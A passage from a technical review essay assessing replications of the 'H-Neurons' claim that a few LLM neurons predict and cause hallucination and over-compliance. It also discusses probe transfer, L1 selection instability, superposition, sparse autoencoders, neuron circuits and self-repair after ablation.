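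In Vaddi and Vaddi's study, transfer was best between law and science, with averages of 0.698 and 0.722. In Mistral-7B, the scores reached 0.873 and 0.845. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest this is because both domains rely on structured reasoning. But the law and science tests are also the only multiple-choice tests in the study, so the question format may explain more of the transfer than the subject does.

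Vankadaru and colleagues' results roughly test this idea, because all their questions are medical. Two of their datasets contain multiple-choice exam questions, and PubMedQA contains yes-or-no questions about research. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on one exam and tested on the other scored 0.762 and 0.821, depending on the direction. The exam probes scored only 0.630 and 0.608 on the expert-labelled PubMedQA questions, and probes trained on those questions scored close to chance on the exams, at 0.555 and 0.543. BioMistral showed a weaker version of the same pattern. In the other two models, even transfer between the exams was near chance, but probes trained and tested on the same exam reached only about 0.6, so they had little signal to transfer.

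When the task stays the same, transfer across subjects looks better. Cavus and colleagues trained a probe on each of three sets of factual questions and tested it on the other two. All six AUROCs were above chance, from 0.626 to 0.868, and the trivia probe did better on biomedical questions than on trivia. In the original study, the trivia probes also worked on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, in all six models.

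Factual recall may still not be a single category. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, had models write academic references from memory and checked each part. They trained separate probes on Qwen2.5-32B's residual stream to detect wrong authors, titles, years, venues and DOIs (the codes that identify papers). The probes had AUROCs of 0.812 to 0.922 on their own fields, but only 0.46 to 0.59 on the others. Part of this failure could be superficial, because each probe was trained only on tokens from its own field, and the digits of a year have little in common with a list of names. But if there were a universal hallucination signal, the probes should still have worked across fields.

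I don't think transfer tests can settle how many mechanisms there are. A probe learns whatever best separates right from wrong answers in its training data, and what it learns may be a sign that the question is hard. Such signs could differ between tasks even if models produce false answers in the same way. Silencing neurons selected in one domain and counting false answers in another would be more informative. Vaddi and Vaddi tried this, but their intervention had no detectable effect even within a domain.

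### Does silencing the neurons reduce errors?

For their fourth check, Cavus and colleagues measured accuracy with the selected neurons silenced, unchanged and doubled. They used 500 questions per condition and five random seeds, and compared the results with those for random neurons from the same layers.

| Model and questions | Unchanged | Silenced | Doubled | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
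| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 0.496 | 0.472 | 0.490 | 0.482 |
| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 0.486 | 0.477 | 0.467 | 0.504 |

Cavus and colleagues' evidence for the original causal claim is weaker than they suggest. They interpret their results as confirming it because silencing the selected neurons changed accuracy significantly in both models (p < 0.001 and p = 0.026) and silencing random neurons did not reproduce the change. On TriviaQA, accuracy fell by 2.4 points with the selected neurons silenced and by 1.4 points with random ones silenced, a loss of 12 correct answers against 7 in a set of 500 questions. The significance test compares the silenced model with the unchanged one. They report no test of the five-question difference, which is needed to show that the selected neurons have a larger effect than random ones. In MedGemma, silencing random neurons changed accuracy by 1.8 points, twice as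 much as silencing the selected ones, and in the opposite direction.

The drop in accuracy is also unexpected. If these neurons make a model hallucinate, silencing them should lead to fewer false answers. The over-compliance hypothesis might explain this. A less compliant model might say "I don't know" more often, including on some questions it would have got right. If the scoring counts refusals as incorrect, as Cavus and colleagues did when labelling their training data, accuracy could fall even as false answers became rarer. We can't determine from accuracy alone whether this happened.

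Other explanations are less favourable. The original study kept only neurons with positive weights, but Cavus and colleagues kept every neuron with a non-zero weight, so their sets may include neurons whose activity signals a correct answer. Doubling the neurons also lowered accuracy in both models, as mild general damage would, and they acknowledge that they did not test for such damage.

Vaddi and Vaddi found essentially no effect when they scaled each domain's neurons by factors from 0 to 3 in three models, using 200 new questions per domain. Setting the neurons to zero raised the error rate by 0.0019 (p = 0.316), or about seven more wrong answers in 3,600. Tripling them lowered it by 0.0006. The errors include wrong sentiment labels and missed code vulnerabilities, so the result is only partly about hallucination.

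The null result does not contradict Gao and colleagues, who reported how scaling affected over-compliance but not how it affected factual errors. Vaddi and Vaddi acknowledge this. But in their literature review they say the original study changed hallucination rates, and Chen and colleagues say it reduced errors in factual question answering. Gao and colleagues reported neither result, so readers who know their paper through later citations may think its causal evidence is stronger than it is.

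Vankadaru and colleagues also compared interventions on selected and random neurons in 16 combinations of models and medical datasets. Changing the selected neurons shifted the output by 0.012 on average, compared with 0.008 for random ones. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.0002 to 0.0096, and none of the 16 comparisons was significant after correction for multiple tests. Stronger interventions did not change correctness either. However, they intervened at a single layer, and some of their test sets contained fewer than 50 hallucinated answers, so they could have missed a modest effect.

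The best evidence that silencing neurons can reduce errors comes from Chen and colleagues' work on citations. They selected neurons separately for each field of a reference and kept only those chosen in more than 60% of 20 resamples, which partly deals with the instability described above. Silencing the title neurons raised title accuracy from 76.3% to 82.8%, and silencing the author neurons raised author accuracy from 17.5% to 23.7%.

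Among the other fields, DOI accuracy barely changed, year accuracy fell from 48.5% to 46.5%, and venue accuracy fell from 41.2% to 35.1%. Each condition had only about 100 references, so a gain of six points is about six references. Quadrupling the title neurons cut title accuracy to 4.7%, but also author accuracy to zero and DOI accuracy to 2.4%, which looks more like broad damage than an effect specific to titles.

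The random control in this study is also puzzling. Silencing random neurons reduced accuracy in all five fields, by 16 points for titles, even though the largest selected set had only 224 of the model's 1.77 million neurons. Similar controls in Vaddi and Vaddi's study had almost no effect. Chen and colleagues' comparison between selected and random neurons gave p = 0.062, and even that may depend on an unusually harmful control. Their result is worth testing on a larger sample, particularly because their model is larger than those in the other repeats.

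### Does the effect on over-compliance replicate?

Nguyen repeated two of the original compliance tests on Gemma 3 4B and added a random-neuron control, which the original paper does not describe. On FaithEval, the test with misleading passages, raising the scaling factor for H-Neurons from 0 to 3 increased the share of answers that followed the passage from 64.2% to 70.5%. With eight random sets of 38 neurons, the share stayed at about 66%. On average, each unit increase in the scaling factor raised the share by 2.09 percentage points for H-Neurons and 0.02 for the random sets.

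FalseQA, which contains questions with false premises, gave a similar result. Acceptance of the premise rose by 4.8 points, with a confidence interval from 1.3 to 8.3, and three random sets showed no clear trend. The slopes are a little smaller than the original average of 3.03 for small models. Nguyen also tested harmful requests, but the result was inconclusive because it depended on how the responses were scored.

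This is better causal evidence than the original study offered, because it shows that not just any 38 neurons would have the same effect. But Nguyen does not say the random neurons were matched for the size of their contributions, so the comparison still has a gap.

Nguyen's prompt also helps answer an earlier objection to the FaithEval test, which is that the benchmark's creators count following the passage as correct. Nguyen told the model to use its own knowledge if the passage conflicted with established facts. Following such a passage was therefore clearly a mistake, and amplifying the neurons made the model do it more often.

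But this is an odd kind of over-compliance, because the model with amplified neurons disregarded what the user had asked it to do. The result fits better with the idea that the neurons make the model rely less on its own knowledge and more on other text in the prompt. Nguyen similarly describes the effect as closer to "content-following" than to obedience.

The effect was also limited to 138 of the 1,000 FaithEval questions. Of the others, 600 got a compliant answer at every scaling factor and 262 never did. The neurons seem to change the answer only when the model was already close to switching.

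Scoring can easily distort an effect of this size. With FaithEval's standard prompt, compliance at the highest scaling factor first appeared to be 63.6%, but in 150 cases the model had written out its answer instead of giving the letter the scoring program expected. After Nguyen matched those answers to the options, the figure rose to 72.1%.

Nguyen's replication covers one model, the smallest of the original six, and *Week 2* acknowledges that the model was not tested for wider damage to its abilities. In a later summary, *Detection Is Not Enough*, Nguyen still defends the detector and the FaithEval effect but thinks the mechanism is more likely distributed than dependent on a single neuron.

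### Claims that still need a retest

None of these researchers repeated the "Are you sure?" test, so the claim that H-Neurons affect sycophancy still rests on the original experiment, for which no control was described. None of them repeated the scaling experiments on the three larger original models (24, 27 and 70 billion parameters). They also did not test whether the neurons predict errors in base models or whether instruction tuning leaves the neurons mostly unchanged, so the claim that H-Neurons originate in pre-training has no independent support yet.

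None of these studies counted false answers and refusals separately while scaling the neurons on ordinary factual questions. Doing so would help to show whether the neurons cause over-compliance or only signal uncertainty.

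## Why can a few neurons be picked out of a signal spread over many?

When Cavus and colleagues resampled their training data, they got a partly different list of H-Neurons each time. We would expect this if many neurons carry the signal and the probe keeps only some of them, but not if only a few dozen neurons carry it. An L1 penalty tends to make a probe keep only some, because it drops neurons that duplicate each other. Even a well-chosen neuron may have several unrelated roles, since a network can use the same neurons to represent many things. For both reasons, a short list of neurons doesn't show that the mechanism is small.

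### Choosing between duplicate neurons

Suppose two neurons have the same score, x, on every response. With weights θ₁ and θ₂, they add θ₁x + θ₂x = (θ₁ + θ₂)x to the probe's total, so its predictions depend only on the sum of the weights. If the best sum is 2, every row of this table fits the data equally well:

| Weight on neuron 1 | Weight on neuron 2 | L1 penalty (sum of sizes) | L2 penalty (sum of squares) |
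|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | −1 | 4 | 10 |

The L1 penalty is the same for every split in which neither weight is negative, so the choice among them is arbitrary and may depend on the order in which the fitting program updates the weights. The L2 penalty is smallest when the weights are equal, so an L2 probe keeps both neurons.

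*Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* (Zou and Hastie, 2005) proves this for linear regression with any number of predictors. The same argument applies to the logistic regression used for H-Neurons, because its fit also depends only on the sum of the two weights.

Real neurons are rarely exact duplicates. When two are nearly identical, L1 usually has a single best solution, but others are almost as good, so replacing a few training examples can change which neuron L1 selects. Zou and Hastie were thinking of genetics, where a study may measure thousands of genes in fewer than 100 samples, and genes in the same biological pathway vary together. A geneticist wants to find the whole pathway, but L1 tends to select only one gene from it.

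Their solution, the elastic net, uses both penalties at once, so that strongly correlated predictors tend to enter or leave the model together. They show that if two weights have the same sign, the gap between them is at most

constant × √(2(1 − ρ)) / λ₂

where ρ is the correlation between the two predictors, λ₂ is the strength of the L2 penalty, and the constant depends on the data. The square root falls from 0.77 at a correlation of 0.7 to 0.14 at 0.99. An elastic net would probably select more H-Neurons than L1 does, and the length of its list would be a better guide to how many neurons carry the signal.

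L1 can also select the wrong member of a group. *A Stable Lasso* (2025) explains that L1 may be unable to distinguish an irrelevant variable from relevant ones if they are strongly correlated. This matters little for prediction but a great deal for interventions, because two neurons with identical activations can have different columns of W_down and so push the residual stream in different directions. The CETT score doesn't account for that difference, so the probe may select a neuron that has no part in producing false answers.

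### Neurons with large scores have an advantage

If neuron B's score is always ten times neuron A's, the two carry the same information, but a weight of 0.2 on B has the same effect as a weight of 2 on A, with a tenth of the L1 penalty. L1 therefore puts all the weight on B. L2 also favours B, with weights of about 0.02 on A and 0.20 on B, so B supplies 99% of their joint contribution. B could still be favoured if it were somewhat less informative than A, as long as the smaller penalty outweighed the poorer fit.

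Zou and Hastie avoid this problem by putting their predictors on a common scale, a step that Gao and colleagues do not mention. One argument for leaving the scores unscaled is that a neuron that contributes more to the residual stream is a more plausible cause of what the model does next. But the list then reflects both how well a neuron predicts errors and how large its contributions are, without showing which criterion got a particular neuron selected.

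### Does the probe read the signal or learn it?

A probe may also be accurate because it has memorised its training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check for this. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the internal vectors of ELMo, an early language model. They also created a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Because the labels have nothing to do with grammar, a probe can only predict them by recognising each word and remembering its label.

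A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes label parts of speech about equally well, but the one with a hidden layer is so good at memorising that its accuracy is much weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes.

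Selectivity is a rough guide at best. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a lookup table is an optimal solution to the control task, and so the task is quite unlike real language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task fell substantially when the probes were applied to a random model instead of a trained one. Control accuracy therefore depends on the model's representations as well as the probe's ability to memorise.

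Gao and colleagues compared their chosen neurons with random ones, using the same labels. A control task would test for memorisation by keeping the chosen neurons and giving each answer that recurs in the dataset a random label, for example. Memorisation is probably not the main reason their probes work, because the probes are linear, use few neurons, and also detected errors on biomedical questions that were not in the training data.

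### Several features in one neuron

Correlated neurons would complicate the search even if every neuron had a single role, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they have several. Interpretability researchers use "feature" for a property of the input that the network represents, such as being in French or mentioning a particular person. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) argue in *Toy Models of Superposition* that networks represent more features than they have neurons by storing them as overlapping directions. This method of storage, called superposition, makes polysemantic neurons unavoidable.

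Here is a small example with three features and two neurons. When a feature is present, it sets the neurons to these values:

- Feature A: neuron 1 = 1, neuron 2 = 0
- Feature B: neuron 1 = −0.6, neuron 2 = 0.8
- Feature C: neuron 1 = −0.6, neuron 2 = −0.8

To detect a feature, the next layer multiplies each neuron's activation by that feature's value for the neuron, adds the two products, and replaces any negative total with zero. If B is present, the total for B is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, the total for A is −0.6, and the total for C is 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28. The totals for A and C become zero, so the next layer detects only B.

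| Feature present | Detected (A, B, C), intact | With neuron 1 silenced | With neuron 2 silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0.64, 0 | 0, 0.36, 0.36 |
| C | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0.64 | 0, 0.36, 0.36 |

Silencing neuron 2 leaves A unchanged but reduces both B and C from 1 to 0.36, and the next layer's input no longer shows which of them is present. Some of B remains because neuron 1 carries part of it.

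The drawback of this arrangement is that features can interfere with each other. If A and B are present together, the neurons' values are 0.4 and 0.8, and the next layer detects each feature at 0.4 instead of 1. This matters little if the features are rare. If each occurs independently on 1% of tokens, A and B occur together on only one token in 10,000.

Elhage and colleagues found that small networks learn such arrangements on their own. They trained networks to compress a list of features x into fewer numbers, h = Wx, and then to recover the list as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. One network had to compress five features of differing importance into two numbers. When the features were almost always present, it stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored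 all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. The data were artificial, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far these results generalise to real networks.

Superposition could mislead a search for hallucination neurons. Suppose B means "the subject is unfamiliar" and C means "the text is in French". C never occurs in a set of English trivia questions, so neuron 2 is active exactly when the subject is unfamiliar. A probe would select it, and it would predict errors well. Silencing it would also make the model worse at handling French, but no test on English trivia would reveal this. Adding French questions to the probe's training data might not help either, because B and C set neuron 2 to 0.8 and −0.8, and the CETT score drops the sign, which makes the two values identical.

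### Polysemantic neurons in language models

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, looked for superposition in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained probes that could use only a fixed number of neurons, sometimes just one, to detect more than 100 features. For compound words such as "social security", they found many single neurons that almost perfectly separated the phrase from others containing only one of its words. On much more varied text, the same neurons responded to many unrelated phrases. In one layer, three polysemantic neurons all responded to "social security". Other inputs activated individual neurons in this group just as strongly, but the sum of the three activations distinguished the phrase almost perfectly.

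Some neurons, mostly in the middle layers, seem to have a single role. One responds to French text. Setting it to zero raised prediction error on French by 8% in the smallest model tested and by 0.2% in the largest, and barely changed the error on other kinds of text. So a single neuron can have a specific effect, though this effect was very small in the largest model.

Even for these neurons, Gurnee and colleagues say it is extremely difficult to prove that a neuron has only one role, because it may also respond to something too rare to appear in the sample. One neuron scored above 0.95 out of 1 as a detector of academic paper titles, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were section headings, which made up too little of the non-title text to affect the score much.

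A set of neurons that together detect a feature may also be a collection of narrower detectors. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of athletes, whom a model might represent with separate neurons for different sports. One can test for this by checking whether the neurons are active on the same inputs, and the test would be worth running on H-Neurons. If one H-Neuron responds to obscure people and another to obscure dates, and they are rarely active together, then H-Neurons are several small mechanisms that researchers have grouped under the name "hallucination".

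A neuron's apparent meaning can also change with the dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) listed the sentences that produced the highest values for each of a sample of neurons in an earlier language model. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a collection of online questions were about the meaning of songs. Those from one set of Wikipedia passages described historical events and began with a date, and those from novels described people taking objects out of pockets and bags. Someone who used only one of these datasets could have confidently given the neuron a misleading label.

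Both annotators saw a pattern in the top ten sentences for 80% of the neurons they examined and 82% of random directions, compared with 14% of randomly chosen sets of ten sentences. A pattern in a neuron's top sentences is therefore not evidence that the neuron is a special unit. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest that the model places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction will resemble each other.

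Their "neurons" are coordinates of the model's final output vector for a sentence, not hidden units in a feed-forward block, so the result is less damaging for H-Neurons. Elhage and colleagues point out that in a vector like the residual stream, nothing in the architecture makes one coordinate more meaningful than any other direction. In a feed-forward block, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with single neurons but doesn't guarantee that they will.

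### Are learned features better units?

If features are overlapping directions, a natural response is to look for the directions themselves. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train for this purpose on a model's recorded activations. It converts an activation vector x into a much longer list z, in which most entries are zero, and then rebuilds x from the list:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

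The function f is nonlinear, and training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λΣ|z_i|, where the second term keeps z sparse. Each entry of z is a candidate feature, and the matching column of W_dec is its direction. In the example above, an SAE with three entries could in principle recover A, B and C from the two neurons' activations.

Recent tests of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have been rather discouraging. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as they are in real text, all four types of SAE reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations. But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all among the most common, while the fourth recovered 43%.

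Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which they fixed some components at random values or kept them close to random starting points. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for how interpretable their features were, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. On a test of whether editing features changes the model's output as intended, the partly random versions scored 0.73 and the fully trained SAEs scored 0.72.

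This is better evidence that the standard tests are weak than that SAE features are meaningless. One of the partly random versions could still learn a good deal, because its directions only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points. A direction of length 1 can then still have a learned component of length 0.6 at right angles to its starting point.

SAEs also have a version of the selection problem. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that even when two training runs produce similar directions, the features active on a given input often differ between the runs.

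Some odd features may come from the training objective. Dorrell (2026) proves in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that an optimal SAE never contains a feature that is active only when another one is. Suppose a model represents "animal" and "dog" separately. Every dog is an animal, so "dog" is active only when "animal" is, and an optimal SAE can't keep both features as they are. It might instead learn one feature for dogs and another for all other animals. A researcher who found these two features could easily misread how the model represents animals.

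SAE features are not especially reliable as causes either. Hoang and Chatterjee (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed individual features, each in many contexts where it was active, and recorded how the model's output scores changed. Few features had a consistent effect along one dimension. Effects were more regular for features tied to fixed information, such as factual attributes, than for those tied to context-dependent operations, but even the more regular effects usually spanned several dimensions.

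### The case for neurons

There is also good evidence that neurons are better units than their reputation suggests. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared neurons with SAE features as parts of circuits, meaning small sets of components that account for a model's behaviour on a task. Their main task was subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents". They measured how strongly Llama 3.1 8B preferred the correct verb, and scored each circuit by

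faithfulness = (circuit only − everything ablated) / (intact model − everything ablated)

Suppose the preference is 5 in the intact model, 1 with everything ablated, and 4.8 when only the circuit works normally. Faithfulness is then (4.8 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.95. Another measure, completeness, uses the same formula but with the circuit ablated and everything else working normally, so its ideal value is 0.

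About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both measures, so the neuron circuits were about as small and faithful as circuits of SAE features. Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because researchers compared them with the feed-forward block's output, which mixes all the neurons' contributions. Using the neurons' own activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better way to estimate each component's influence closed the remaining gap with SAE circuits.

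Another experiment used 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Scaling the activation of a single neuron changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

These circuits largely avoid the statistical problem with H-Neurons because Arora and colleagues selected neurons by estimating how much each one's change in activation between two versions of a sentence affects the output. Duplicate neurons with the same effect get the same score, so both are selected. A neuron that is active at the same time but has no effect on the output gets a score near zero.

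The results do not show that each neuron has only one role. A neuron that helps with verb agreement might do something different in other text. The tasks are also much narrower than hallucination or sycophancy, with one-word answers and an obvious alternative to compare them with. Even so, the circuit for the Dallas question contained 257 neurons, from which Arora and colleagues hand-picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions.

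*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) helps reconcile these findings with superposition. It studies transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to predict a feed-forward block's output from its input. In the later layers of models from three families, transcoder features that closely matched a single neuron accounted for about half of all feature activity.

These were also the features most likely to reappear when training started from a different random seed. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, a transcoder with about a million features shared only about 22,000 of them with a retrained copy. The layer has 10,240 neurons, or 20,480 units counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. The number of reproducible features was therefore only slightly larger than the number of units in the layer.

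Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that a neuron's meaning is clearer when the neuron is more active. In an automated test, the strongest activations of neurons were about as easy to tell apart by meaning as those of transcoder features, but neurons did noticeably worse across the full range of activations. Transcoders were also much better at capturing very specific features. For common two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature activated most strongly on the right phrase 75.6% of the time, while the best neuron almost never did. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons were active in one layer. Transcoder features that combined two to four neurons represented the colour more cleanly.

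Their results cover only base models, whereas Gao and colleagues selected and scaled H-Neurons in instruction-tuned models. If the pattern also holds in instruction-tuned models, it suggests two improvements to the H-Neuron method. Researchers should treat positive and negative activations as different signals, which the CETT score does not allow. They should also examine strong and weak activations separately, because tripling a neuron's activation affects both. A neuron's meaning is least clear on tokens where it is only weakly active, and tripling its activation there may make later layers respond as if some feature were strongly present.

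### What a list of neurons can support

A paper can safely report that the activity of 35 particular neurons predicts errors. Calling them "the hallucination neurons" also implies that other neurons would not predict errors as well, and that these neurons mainly relate to hallucination. Selecting neurons with an L1 penalty does not support either claim. The share of neurons selected, such as "less than 0.1%", is also not an estimate of how much of the network is involved.

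Repeated pruning is a fairly simple way to better estimate how many neurons carry the signal. Gurnee and colleagues recommend it because the sparsest probe can miss important neurons that are redundant in the training data. The researcher trains a probe, removes the neurons it selected, trains another on the rest, and continues until the probes stop working. If the tenth list of 35 neurons predicted errors as well as the first, at least 350 neurons would carry the signal. If the second list were already useless, there would be much stronger evidence that the original neurons are special.

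Redundancy also makes interventions harder to interpret. Changing a small set of neurons can change what a model does. In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) could often make a model perform a task by optimising changes to fewer than 0.1% of its "neurons", by which they mean units in the outputs of attention heads. But if the selected neurons are a sample from a larger group, silencing them leaves the others active. A small effect might then mean that the whole group matters little, or that the remaining neurons were enough to produce the behaviour.

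## What does an ablation show when the rest of the network compensates?

When a researcher ablates a neuron or an attention head, every later component receives a different input. The measured result therefore combines the loss of the ablated component's own contribution with any changes in how later components behave. The ablation understates the component's role if those changes make up for the loss, and overstates it if the altered input makes later components malfunction.

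### Direct and total effects

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Because components add their outputs to the residual stream, each logit is roughly a sum of their contributions. A component's direct effect is how much the logit would change if its contribution were removed and every other component kept its output from the intact run. An ordinary ablation measures the component's total effect, which also includes the effect of later components recomputing their outputs.

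Suppose the correct answer has a logit of 9.0, and one attention head adds 2.0 of it. With everything else held fixed, removing the head would lower the logit to 7.0. But when later layers recompute, they contribute 1.4 more than before, so the logit is 8.4 and the ablation shows a drop of only 0.6. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, call the difference self-repair:

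self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect = −0.6 − (−2.0) = 1.4

Later layers can also add to the drop. If they contribute 1.5 less than before, the ablation shows a drop of 3.5. Those layers may have needed information from the head, in which case 3.5 is a fair measure of its importance, or they may have malfunctioned on an unfamiliar input. The ablation alone doesn't distinguish these cases.

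The model's dependence on the head is 0.6, because that is what it loses without the head. But the head's direct effect in ordinary use is 2.0, which is closer to what people mean when they say that a component produces a behaviour. Direct effects can still miss the influence of an early neuron, because it may affect the answer entirely through later components.

Compensation is most misleading when either of two components is enough for a behaviour:

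| Components removed | Does the behaviour occur? |
|---|---|
| None | Yes |
| A | Yes |
| B | Yes |
| A and B | No |

Someone who tested A and B separately would wrongly conclude that neither matters. Testing every pair of neurons would correct this mistake, but the 348,160 neurons in Gemma 3 4B form about 61 billion pairs, and a behaviour might have more than two interchangeable causes.

### The hydra effect

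In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared direct and total effects in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with the output it gave on a different prompt, repeated this with 15 different prompts, and recorded how each later layer's direct effect changed.

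For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though an ablation removes a contribution and may also disrupt later layers. After one attention layer was ablated, a slightly later one often contributed more to the answer, and some late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the logit of the leading token, lowered it less. At middle layers, these two changes restored about 70% of the lost logit, the same proportion as in the example above.

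Compensation was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where the ablated layer's direct effect accounted for 92% of the variation in the network's response. Almost all of that response came from feed-forward blocks lowering the logit less than they did before the ablation, so little of it was a backup taking over the lost function.

The 70% figure comes from removing whole layers on one kind of prompt. Rushing and Nanda tested single attention heads on ordinary text, using up to a million tokens, in models from several families. They concentrated on the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect. Self-repair occurred for many heads in later layers, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes later components overcompensated, so removing the head raised the correct token's logit.

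### Repair without a backup

Rushing and Nanda found that some of the compensation is a side effect of normalisation. Before the model computes its logits, a step called LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a number S, which is proportional to the stream's length. Ablating a head usually shortens the stream, so the new divisor S′ is smaller and all the remaining contributions grow. For a head in the last layer, the change in the logit is

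change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Ablating the head then changes the logit by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, instead of −0.5. The 2% change in the divisor offsets more than a third of the head's contribution, even though no other component's output has changed.

On average, LayerNorm offset about 30% of a head's direct effect. The figure is rough because Rushing and Nanda limited each token's value to between 0 and 100% to keep extreme cases from dominating the average. Elsewhere they describe the 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity.

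One remedy is to measure the margin between the logits of the correct token and its strongest competitor. Scaling all logits up by 2% adds 0.2 to a logit of 10 but only 0.02 to a margin of 1. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, found that the choice between raw logit and margin can reverse a result. In GPT-2, removing the components that supported a token appeared to raise its raw logit.

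Another mechanism, which Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure, could produce the numbers in the opening example. Suppose a head adds 2.0 to a logit, and a later neuron responds to the head's output by subtracting 1.4. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.6. The calculation treats the 1.4 difference as self-repair, but nothing has replaced the head. Here the ablation gives a sensible estimate of the head's net contribution, and the direct effect overstates it.

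A few neurons often account for much of the anti-erasure on a given token. For one head in Llama-7B, the most responsive of the 11,008 neurons in the last layer offset at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But different neurons respond on different prompts. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Identifying the neurons that compensate on one prompt would therefore not reliably predict which ones compensate on another.

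It is unclear why trained models should compensate at all, since nobody ablates them in ordinary use. Rushing and Nanda tentatively suggest that each layer corrects errors remaining in the residual stream. If an early head fails to do its task, the resulting error stays in the stream, and a later head can correct it. This would explain why several heads can perform the same task. But they also noticed that some heads with basic roles, such as continuing a repeated sequence, do not seem to have replacements. There is no good way yet to predict which behaviours will survive an ablation.

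### Finding the backups

The best-documented backups are in GPT-2 Small. They were found using prompts that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and break off just as John is giving something to someone. The correct continuation is "Mary", and researchers measure how much higher the model scores it than "John". Three attention heads, called name movers, do much of the copying of the correct name into the output. Earlier research identified eight more heads that become more active when the name movers are removed.

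*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the three name movers lowers the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' combined contribution rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

Their method for finding backups is to ablate each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen primary set, and subtract:

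score = size of effect without the primary set − size of effect in the intact model

If ablating a head changes the output by 0.1 in the intact model and by 0.9 without the name movers, the head's score is 0.8. An irrelevant head might change the output by 0.1 in both cases, and a head with an important but unrelated role might change it by 0.9 in both. Both heads would score 0.

Gong and colleagues prove that tests of single components in the intact model can't always distinguish a completely dormant backup from an irrelevant component. In GPT-2 Small, their score identified the known backups with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. With the name movers removed, they also forced the eight highest-scoring heads to keep their original outputs. This lowered the margin by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random heads, so the selected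 heads were compensating.

The method has worked less well elsewhere. Across four kinds of mechanism, the average rank correlation between a head's score and the repair it performed was only 0.12. The method also requires the researcher to know the primary set in advance, which is a serious obstacle to studying hallucination.

Some mechanisms may have no compact backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuits that handle animacy (roughly, whether something is alive) in four models, then searched for replacements. It found almost nothing in any of them, though the search could have missed a backup spread over many components.

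### Is every ablation a dose?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair is part of how later components always respond to the strength of an earlier component's signal, rather than a reaction to damage. In their account, an ablation is just one way to change that strength.

They asked models whether statements were true or false, and paired each true statement with a false one that differed in a single attribute. Let a be a neuron's activation on one statement and a′ its activation on the partner. The midpoint is m = (a + a′)/2 and the contrast is Δ = a′ − a. Setting the neuron to a value v then gives a dose of

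λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

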